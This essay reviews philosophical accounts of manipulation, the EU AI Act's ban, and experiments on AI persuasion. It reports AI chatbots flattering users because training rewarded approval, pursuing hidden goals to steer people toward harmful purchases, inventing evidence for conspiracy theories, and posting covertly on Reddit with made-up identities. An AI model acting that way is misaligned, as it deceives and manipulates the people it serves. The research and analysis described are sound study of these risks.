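Another idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. The model case is a subliminal advert that makes people buy a drink without thinking about it. Taken literally, this definition covers very little, because adverts that powerful probably don't exist. It also leaves out Janice's case, since she presumably thought hard about her trip before she cancelled it.

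A definition of manipulation that covers every influence other than an appeal to reason is too broad. A graphic picture on a cigarette packet may give a smoker no new information, and a smart suit is little evidence of how someone will do a job, yet neither seems manipulative.

Some philosophers therefore argue that manipulation interferes with reasoning rather than bypassing it. Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators exploit a person's ability to respond to reasons and turn it against them. This account fits the case of a reader who thinks carefully about a summary after someone has removed the inconvenient facts. But it leaves open which reasons count. Janice's parents' fear may give her a moral reason to stay at home even if staying does not benefit her, so it is unclear whether Mike interfered with her reasoning or contributed to it.

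### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In 1996 Noggle proposed that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. People's attention can also fall short, if they focus on something that matters little to their choice. A drug company could therefore manipulate patients with an entirely accurate leaflet that made them notice only a rival product's rarest side effect.

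Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation means inducing an actual fault or inducing what the influencer regards as a fault. In Barnhill's story, Mike sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty. He manipulated her under the first definition, provided her guilt was excessive, but not under the second. AI makes the choice between definitions harder to avoid, because it is unclear whether a language model regards any emotion as unsuitable.

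Pressure causes more trouble for the account. A teenager who nags for a new phone until a parent gives in hasn't caused a false belief or a misplaced emotion. Noggle's newer theory, the "Mistake Account" of 2025, defines manipulation as any influence that works by inducing a mistake. It treats giving in as another kind of mistake, in which the parent acts against their own better judgement. But a parent who calmly decides that peace is worth the price of a phone has arguably made no mistake.

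### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own account, someone manipulates if they try to get another person to do, think or feel something and choose their method without caring whether it reveals any reasons for it. Mike manipulates Janice if he picked the line about fear because it would work and didn't care whether it showed her a good reason to stay at home. Klenk first called this careless influence, but changed the term to indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) because manipulators often plan with great care.

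The later version also replaces intention with function as a criterion for manipulation. The function of YouTube's "watch next" system is to keep people watching, and it selects videos that do so, whether or not they give viewers a good reason to watch. Klenk therefore regards its influence as manipulative, whatever its designers intended.

The drawback of this account is its breadth. Moti Gorin describes a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she expects sound arguments to win. Klenk thinks she still acts manipulatively. Yet the voters get good reasons and can judge them, so it is hard to see how she has manipulated them. Under the account, parents who get a small child to cooperate without explaining why are also manipulators, though Klenk adds that this kind of manipulation is often permissible. He acknowledges that his view could classify too many generative AI systems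 as manipulative.

### Four dimensions for AI systems

Some philosophers doubt that one definition can cover every case. Shlomo Cohen, for instance, argues that cases only resemble clear examples of manipulation to a greater or lesser degree. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, also avoid a single definition. They describe four dimensions on which an AI system's influence can vary:

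- Incentive: influencing people in a certain way increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it were planning to have that influence.
- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: people end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which shows how a system's actions affect its reward. The system has an incentive to control something if a path from action to reward runs through it:

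recommended video → viewer's habits → later viewing time → reward

A system rewarded for viewing time over several months has an incentive to change people's habits in ways that increase later viewing. A reward for only the next click doesn't create this incentive, because habits change too slowly to affect it. An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since a language model can copy manipulative passages from novels without gaining anything from their effect on readers.

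Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Janice fits neither description, because she didn't agree to the guilt trip but Mike left her free to go to New York. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) more cautiously treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

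Judging whether a system caused harm requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. For a social media feed, the alternative could be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no social media at all, and the answer could depend on which one is used. People also disagree about which changes are harmful, especially in politics.

Harm doesn't separate manipulation from incidental influence either. An accidentally slanted summary could lead someone to refuse a treatment they need, and a chatbot that tricks a user into seeing a doctor might save their life. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can be justified, but they think it always reduces personal autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would need evidence of any loss of autonomy.

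### Intent without a mind

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a manipulative reply that a system produces once at random. It leaves open whether the system is conscious or has moral status.

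Researchers can test for intent by changing what the behaviour achieves. Suppose a chatbot whose training rewarded high user ratings praises bad business plans. Researchers could train a copy with raters who penalise empty praise. If the copy stops flattering people, the original's flattery probably depended on its effect on ratings. A chatbot that was only imitating gushing text from the internet would be more likely to keep flattering them.

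That result would show that the ratings shaped the chatbot's behaviour through training, but not that the chatbot plans anything during a conversation. To test for planning, researchers could tell the original chatbot that a particular user gives low ratings to praise. If it immediately praised that user less, that would suggest it considers the effect of its replies. But it might also have interpreted the remark as a request for candour, so the researchers would need to vary the wording.

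Hal Ashton's definition, which draws on criminal law, is stricter. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it and benefits from it. The flattering chatbot meets the first two conditions, because it could have criticised the plan and can read the user's reply. Researchers would find it much harder to establish whether the chatbot foresees that reply, because they can't easily inspect what a language model represents internally.

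### Whose intention counts

Even if the system has no intentions, the people around it do. A developer chooses the training data and rewards, a deployer (the company or group that offers the system to the public) writes its instructions, and a user decides what to ask. The deployer's intention is often the easiest to establish because it may be written in the instructions, as it was in the social media experiment by Jakesch and colleagues.

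Influence can be legitimate when the user intends it. Someone who asks a chatbot to talk them out of smoking has agreed to the attempt. But a user who asks for a message that will make their sister feel guilty is the one manipulating her, using the chatbot as a tool.

Cases in which nobody intended the effect are hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several responses. Philosophers could stop requiring manipulation to be intentional, deny that the system manipulates anyone, or say that it does so only in a looser sense. They could also blame a designer who took too little care to prevent the effect. The last response resembles Marcia Baron's argument that people can manipulate through recklessness, when they aim to get their way and don't care how.

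Judging influence by the designer's care has the advantage that the verdict can change as the designer learns more. A company may not have foreseen that rewarding a model for high ratings would lead it to flatter users. If the company finds out and keeps the same rewards because flattered users come back, it can no longer call the effect an accident.

### Five cases

The verdicts below are inferences from the definitions, since the philosophers did not write about these particular cases.

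| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing or impairing reason | Faulty beliefs or emotions | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral-looking summary with a slant from its training data | No, nobody intended it | No, nobody intended it | No, nobody attempted it | Probably not, if its function is to inform |
| The same slant on a company's orders | Yes | Yes, if it is meant to impair readers' judgement | Yes, if the company knows that it misleads | Yes, if the company cares only about the effect |
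| A chatbot that openly argues with true evidence | No | No | No, unless its selection of facts misleads | Only if it uses evidence just because evidence works |
| The same chatbot with orders to hide its goal | Yes | Only on the broader versions | Yes, about the chatbot's purpose | Yes, hiding the goal reveals no reasons |
| A system that flatters because training rewarded flattery | Only if the system can have intent | Only if the system can have intent | Only if the system can attempt something | Yes |

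The two summaries could be identical and have the same effect on readers. The difference is in what the company ordered, so an experiment on readers could never show which one was manipulative. To find out, investigators would need the company's instructions, emails or training records.

There is evidence that a chatbot is more persuasive when its goal is hidden. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy with facts and had instructions not to reveal its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who were told nothing about the chatbot, and by 6.3 points among people who saw its instructions beforehand. Nearly everyone in both groups realised they were talking to an AI, so the important difference was what they knew about its purpose.

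People who saw the chatbot's instructions also learned that it was told to hide its goal, which could have put them off by itself, so this isn't quite a comparison between an open chatbot and a secretive one. A chatbot that was open from the start might have persuaded them more. The secretive chatbot's evidence may also have been sound, in which case some people were misled about the chatbot but still ended up with a better-informed opinion of the policy.

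The accounts differ most over flattery. Three of them require that someone intended or attempted the influence, and the only candidate is the system. Klenk's account clearly counts flattery as manipulation, because it results from training the system to win users' approval. But the same training also rewards clear and accurate explanations when users like them. If approval explains those answers too, the account makes them just as manipulative as the flattery, which is hard to accept. Klenk's account could avoid this conclusion if the training also rewarded accuracy for its own sake, but the verdict would then depend on training details that outsiders rarely know.

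### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems without choosing between these theories. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025, sets conditions that must all be met:

- The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
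- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Under the Act's preamble, the techniques can include ones that people notice but cannot control or resist. The ban can therefore cover some open pressure, which the hidden-influence account leaves out. Significant harm includes serious damage to someone's health or finances, and can build up over time. Ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not manipulative in itself.

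The words "objective or the effect" mean that a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone set out to distort people's behaviour. The word "purposefully", however, seems to require intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which discusses the 2023 draft, connects the word with the kind of intent that Carroll and colleagues describe, a systematic pattern in the system's behaviour as opposed to chance. The European Commission takes a similarly broad view in its guidelines of February 2025, under which a system can be covered if it learned manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback without anyone intending it. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice decides the final interpretation.

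The summary with an accidental slant almost certainly falls outside the ban, because it involves no purposeful technique. If a company ordered the slant, the ban could apply to a summary that led patients to abandon an effective treatment, but it is very unlikely to apply to one that led them to buy a kettle. The chatbot that argues openly also falls outside the ban, though Article 50 requires its provider to make sure users know they are talking to an AI.

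Hiding the chatbot's goal could count as a deceptive technique under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, but the ban would apply only if the harm were significant. Talking someone out of their savings could meet that test, unlike talking them into signing a harmless petition. Article 5 also requires a decision, so it does not cover a chatbot that only changes opinions, which are what most experiments on AI influence measured.

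Flattery is the most uncertain case. On the Commission's reading, a learned habit of flattering users could qualify as a manipulative technique, and a user who stopped taking their medication after a chatbot confirmed their delusions could suffer serious harm. A regulator would still have to show that the flattery caused the decision. The fine for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the company would have good reason to dispute that link.

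Causation is hard to prove for any one person. Suppose 10 in 100 users of a drug would stop taking it anyway, and 15 in 100 stop after talking to a flattering chatbot. If the chatbot persuaded nobody to continue, it caused 5 of the 15 decisions, so the chance that it caused any particular one is a third. The Act's reference to a group of persons may help, because comparing the two rates can show that the chatbot changed the group's behaviour even if nobody can say which five people it affected.

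## Conversations designed to persuade

Chatbots instructed to change people's minds usually succeed to some extent, at least for a few minutes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave the chatbot in their experiment persuasion instructions from an earlier, much larger project on what makes a chatbot persuasive.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. On average, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved opinion 41% and 52% more, respectively, than a 200-word message written by the same model.

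The researchers also compared different models, training methods and instructions.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
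| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Information about the person | 0.43 |

The largest difference was between two versions of the same model. They were thought to be the same size, so the difference probably came from post-training, when developers adapt a model already trained on a vast amount of text. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tried training for persuasion directly, using 56,283 conversations to teach a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model chose one. This raised the effect of a small Llama model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large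 company's model or its safeguards.

Personal information helped surprisingly little. The researchers gave some chatbots the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party, but no method added more than a point. One reason may be that any chatbot can adapt to what the person says during the conversation. A company with years of someone's messages might gain more from them than these chatbots did from a short questionnaire.

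Telling the chatbot to use facts made it more persuasive than telling it to use strategies from psychology. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens sympathetically and asks about the person's experiences. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation between all the versions of the chatbot. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because an instruction to use facts may also make replies longer or more confident.

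Chatbots that made more claims also made more false ones. Software rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was instructed to use facts and 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. Chatbots of this type made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

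The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than a cause of the persuasion. Telling one Llama model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test of whether lying helps, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

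### Voters in three countries

*Science* published this work in December 2025. At the same time, *Nature* published *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* by Lin and colleagues, which tested the same kind of conversation on elections. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that promoted one side or the other and measured changes in opinions and voting intentions.

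The American experiment had 2,306 participants and took place before the 2024 presidential election. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the median conversation lasted about six minutes and participants knew they were talking to AI. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Donald Trump moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards him. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts the larger effect at about four times that of the average advertisement tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

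Chatbots had larger effects in experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, where they moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. Scientific American reports that the biggest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points when the chatbot argued for the measure. American voters had probably heard most of the arguments about Trump and Harris many times, but few would have had a settled view on psychedelics.

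The researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland switched, as did one in 25 in the United States. The article doesn't say how many people change their answer without a persuasive conversation, so the chatbots may not have caused every switch. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, noted that intentions "aren't the same as actual votes". About a third of the American effect remained after a month.

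PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that the chatbots lost more than half their persuasive power when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Rand thinks these chatbots reproduced a pattern in their training data, since studies have found that right-leaning content on the internet is less accurate.

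### Debaters, canvassers and AI

A chatbot may do well in these experiments only because people find any attentive partner persuasive. In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this by comparing AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human. Most of the conversations were about UK policies, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

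The human persuaders included the best performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue for and had about eight hours of paid research time. They could also win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
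|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, review which of their conversations had worked and see what the AI would have written at any point. It made them slightly more persuasive, but the improvement could easily be due to chance.

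The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

This suggests that the AI won by supplying more information, not by arguing more skilfully. But the limit changed the length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The typed format also favours AI, and a face-to-face debate might have a different winner. Debaters can speak several times faster than they typed in this study, and they couldn't use prepared answers because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting.

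The AI was also better at raising money. In a final experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, but its canvassers don't normally work by text. The donors were also giving away only a small bonus.

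Five to ten months later, the AI's lead over human persuaders on policies had mostly disappeared, falling to 1.5 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen to 0.4 points, which was indistinguishable from zero, so the AI's effect faded no faster than theirs.

### Persuading people of false claims

Both sides of a policy debate can usually find some true facts in their favour, but a false factual claim has less real evidence to support it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether this puts a dishonest chatbot at a disadvantage. In four experiments, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Fact-checking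 software classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false and 2% as true.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The third instructed the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models with their usual safeguards but allowed them to invent evidence.

| Chatbot | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory, in points | Fall in belief when arguing against it, in points | False claims when arguing for it |
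|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When the models were not instructed to be accurate, the true side was not consistently more persuasive. Gemini changed people's beliefs more when it argued against the theories, but Claude and Grok changed them more when arguing in favor. Very large changes were more common, though, when the model argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for.

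In the fourth experiment, when the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to argue for a conspiracy theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The other three newer models followed the instruction in 88–97% of conversations. Developers can therefore build a model that refuses, but making models more capable doesn't automatically make them refuse.

Participants had little sense that the chatbot was misleading them. In the first experiment, people who heard the chatbot argue for a theory rated its arguments as stronger than did people who heard it argue against one, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. This may be partly because the chatbot, like a sycophantic one, was agreeing with something they already found somewhat credible.

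Afterwards, the researchers told these participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The harm was reversible, but few people who hear a false claim outside a study get a personal rebuttal minutes later.

The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two-thirds and left arguments against it almost as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the chatbot didn't argue for the theory as instructed. These made up 14.8% of the total, and they lowered belief by 14.4 points. If x is the rise in belief in the other 85.2%, then

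0.852 × x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55

so x is about 7.8 points. The standard chatbot's figure was 11.9. Refusals therefore explain a little under half of the reduction, and weaker arguments explain the rest.

### When the evidence may be false

Counting the facts on one side is a reasonable way to judge a case if the facts are true. Suppose an honest advocate can find 12 facts in favour of a true theory but only four in favour of a false one. Someone who hears 12 facts has a good reason to believe the theory. But an advocate that can invent facts can offer 12 for either theory, so the listener can't use the number of facts to judge which theory is true.

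People do not seem to adjust for a persuader's inaccuracy, and they can hardly check 37 claims in the middle of a conversation. In the debating experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' impression that the persuader had lied. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

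The conspiracy experiments suggest that the content of the claims matters too. Standard GPT-4o made about 12.6 relevant checkable claims per conversation, averaged over both sides. Instructions to be accurate hardly changed that number (12.0) but made its case for the theories much weaker. This seems to conflict with the earlier result that a Llama model gained nothing from making up information. But that model was arguing about policies, where it could find plenty of real facts and had less need to invent any. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of subject directly.

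Telling a chatbot to be accurate also can't prevent it from misleading people with true statements. In the first three experiments, chatbots that argued for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations. A chatbot can mention a real government cover-up from the 1960s and let the reader infer that another is under way, without saying anything false that a fact-checker could correct.

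In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to share it. The share who would publicly support the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after people heard the case against it. The case for the theory raised that share by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which was not statistically significant, and by less with Gemini. People may be more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong can embarrass them. The researchers measured only intentions, because they did not want anyone to spread conspiracy theories.

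### Eight weeks of everyday use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic that the researchers had chosen or asked them to name, whereas most people use chatbots for other purposes. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Paying people to take part ensures that they receive the message, so these experiments measure only whether they accept it.

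*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, and people in the third then each had one openly persuasive conversation.

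Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a question with two possible answers, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. If the groups were equal in size and the analysis didn't adjust for earlier attitudes, the 95% confidence interval for the hidden persuasion would run from about −0.05 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero but is very unlikely to be close to 0.36.

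The result could mean that the subject rarely came up, or that the hidden arguments had little effect when it did. Kalla's abstract gives the average effect across everyone in the group, but not how often the policy came up. If the chatbot could influence only people who raised the subject, then

effect on people who raised it = 0.034 ÷ share who raised it

| Share of people who raised the policy | Average effect on them, in standard deviations |
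|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

If only one person in ten raised the policy, the hidden arguments would have influenced those people about as much as the open conversation did. If everyone raised it, their effect would have been less than a tenth as large.

Low exposure is probably a large part of the explanation. Few people use chatbots for news, and someone who wants help with a spreadsheet has no reason to mention an economic policy. The effect of a remark in the first week also had up to seven weeks to fade, which may have contributed. Secrecy is an unlikely cause, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people resisted a chatbot more when they knew its aim. A few sentences slipped into an answer about something else may persuade less than a conversation devoted to the argument.

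The distinction matters for predicting what other chatbots could do. If the subject rarely came up, a chatbot could have a much larger effect by raising it unprompted, or by slanting its answers on subjects people ask about every week, such as health. If the arguments had little effect even on people who received them, more exposure would make less difference.

Researchers could settle this by using chat logs to find everyone in the first two groups who raised the policy, then comparing their attitudes at the end. The comparison would still be randomized because the chatbots behave identically until someone mentions the policy, so the hidden persuasion can't affect who mentions it.

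Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. This is a strong argument about chatbots that people use for their own purposes, but it applies less to a campaign that initiates contact with voters.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, some American campaigns used chatbots to text voters. The chatbots answered voters' questions using material the campaign had supplied, and in some cases tried to change voters' minds. CBS News reports that one Democratic firm, Vector Political, had sent more than 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, had conversations with about 400 of the 23,000 people his campaign texted, or 1.7%.

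These figures come from the firm and the campaign. If one in 25 of Vector's 35,000 conversations changed someone's stated vote, as in the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, the 3 million texts would have changed about 1,400 stated votes, or roughly one for every 2,100 texts. The true number may be lower, because people who answer a campaign's texts may already support it. Vector says it trained its chatbot in deep canvassing, one of the strategies that persuaded people less than a plain instruction to persuade did in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

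However, a partner at Vector said that 10–20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for at least an hour. The texts may also have prompted supporters to vote, just as the petition chatbots of Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues mainly prompted existing supporters to sign.

Advertisers used AI on a much larger scale. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* cites the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising and counted close to 300 AI-generated advertisements, mostly from Republican sponsors. Spending on such advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. One showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. These advertisements were one-way, so we can infer little about them from the results for persuasive conversations.

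Foreign governments also used AI in covert campaigns, but many of these struggled to attract an audience. The analysis firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own networks.

The Democrats won by a wide margin, and Talarico beat the opponent whose campaign had released the Bible video. These results can't show whether the advertisements worked, because nobody can observe the same election with no advertisements. Without the video, Talarico might have won by more, or by less if the video had put voters off his opponent. Comparing places that saw many AI advertisements with places that saw few doesn't solve the problem, because campaigns choose where to spend their money, often according to how close the race is.

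In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if persuasive AI worked outside studies, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign can use it. The same objection applies to this argument. A huge effect might well be visible, but one that moved a close race by half a percentage point would be lost among the other influences on the vote. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues more cautiously that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real-world influence, which fits both Kalla's result and the low reply rates.

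Campaigns could measure the effect of their own texts fairly cheaply. They would randomly choose half the numbers on a list, text only those, and later survey both halves about how they voted. They could also check public records of who turned out. They would have to compare everyone they texted, including the 98% who never replied, with everyone they didn't text. Otherwise, they could mistake a willingness to chat for persuasion. At that reply rate, the average effect would be tiny, so the test would need a very long list.

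## How AI systems come to manipulate users

The campaigns that texted voters told their chatbots what to argue for, and an operator could just as easily tell a chatbot to frighten people or lie to them. A chatbot may also manipulate its users because a company profits from it, or because training rewarded replies that happened to be manipulative. These causes can overlap, since a shop that wants its chatbot to push a product will usually instruct it to.

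### Instructions to manipulate

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed made-up dilemmas with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Some chose between products, such as fitness trackers or weight-loss medications. Others chose how to handle a personal problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products were a probable scam, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but an expensive subscription. Participants rated all the options, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again.

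The neutral chatbot had instructions to help the user. The manipulative one had a hidden goal, with 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, none for the good option and 50 for either of the other two. A third chatbot had the same goal and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

| Chatbot | Switched to a harmful option: purchases | Switched to a harmful option: personal problems |
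|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with a list of techniques | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the manipulative one, which would make the gap 26.5 points instead of 33.1.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to manipulate people, because the list of techniques added almost nothing. But the version without the list also had each participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the weaknesses that went with them. Between 76% and 87% of participants called the manipulative chatbots helpful. In the purchase dilemmas, 13% of people who used the version without the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those who used the version with it. Participants had nothing at stake, though, and might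 be more careful with their own money.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Google DeepMind, measured separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how well it changes minds. Its nine experiments covered public policy, investments and food supplements, and involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. One version of Gemini 3 Pro had a covert goal, such as talking people into a riskier fund, and instructions to use tactics like guilt, fear and false urgency. A second version had the covert goal but instructions not to invent information or deceive anyone. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

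In the policy conversations, another language model found at least one of eight tactics in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. If the tactics occurred at random, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one at the lower rate (1 − 0.912⁵), compared with about 84% at the higher rate.

Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy or got them to sign a petition, and both did better than the cards. The version instructed to manipulate had an advantage on only a few measures, such as strengthening people's existing preference for one of the funds. The tactics therefore seem to have added little to what a model with a covert goal could already do.

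Akbulut and colleagues also compared individual tactics. People were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it disparaged other groups. These correlations don't show which tactics work, because the model may have appealed to fear mainly when people were already resisting.

The comparison with the cards is also hard to interpret, because a chatbot can answer questions and hold people's attention, so its advantage over a card does not measure manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), which announced the results for Google DeepMind, cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

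### Covert accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on people who, unlike the participants in those experiments, had not agreed to take part. The researchers used AI accounts to post more than 1,500 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. For some comments, they first used a language model to guess the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. Models then wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model picked the one to publish.

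The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

In June 2026, Jaidka and Ahmed published an analysis of 1,532 of the comments. About 43% claimed an identity for the writer, such as a profession or a nationality, and 65% appealed to personal experience. Language models wrote the comments, so these experiences were invented. One account claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts. About 93% of the comments disagreed with or corrected the other person, although 73% also conceded something.

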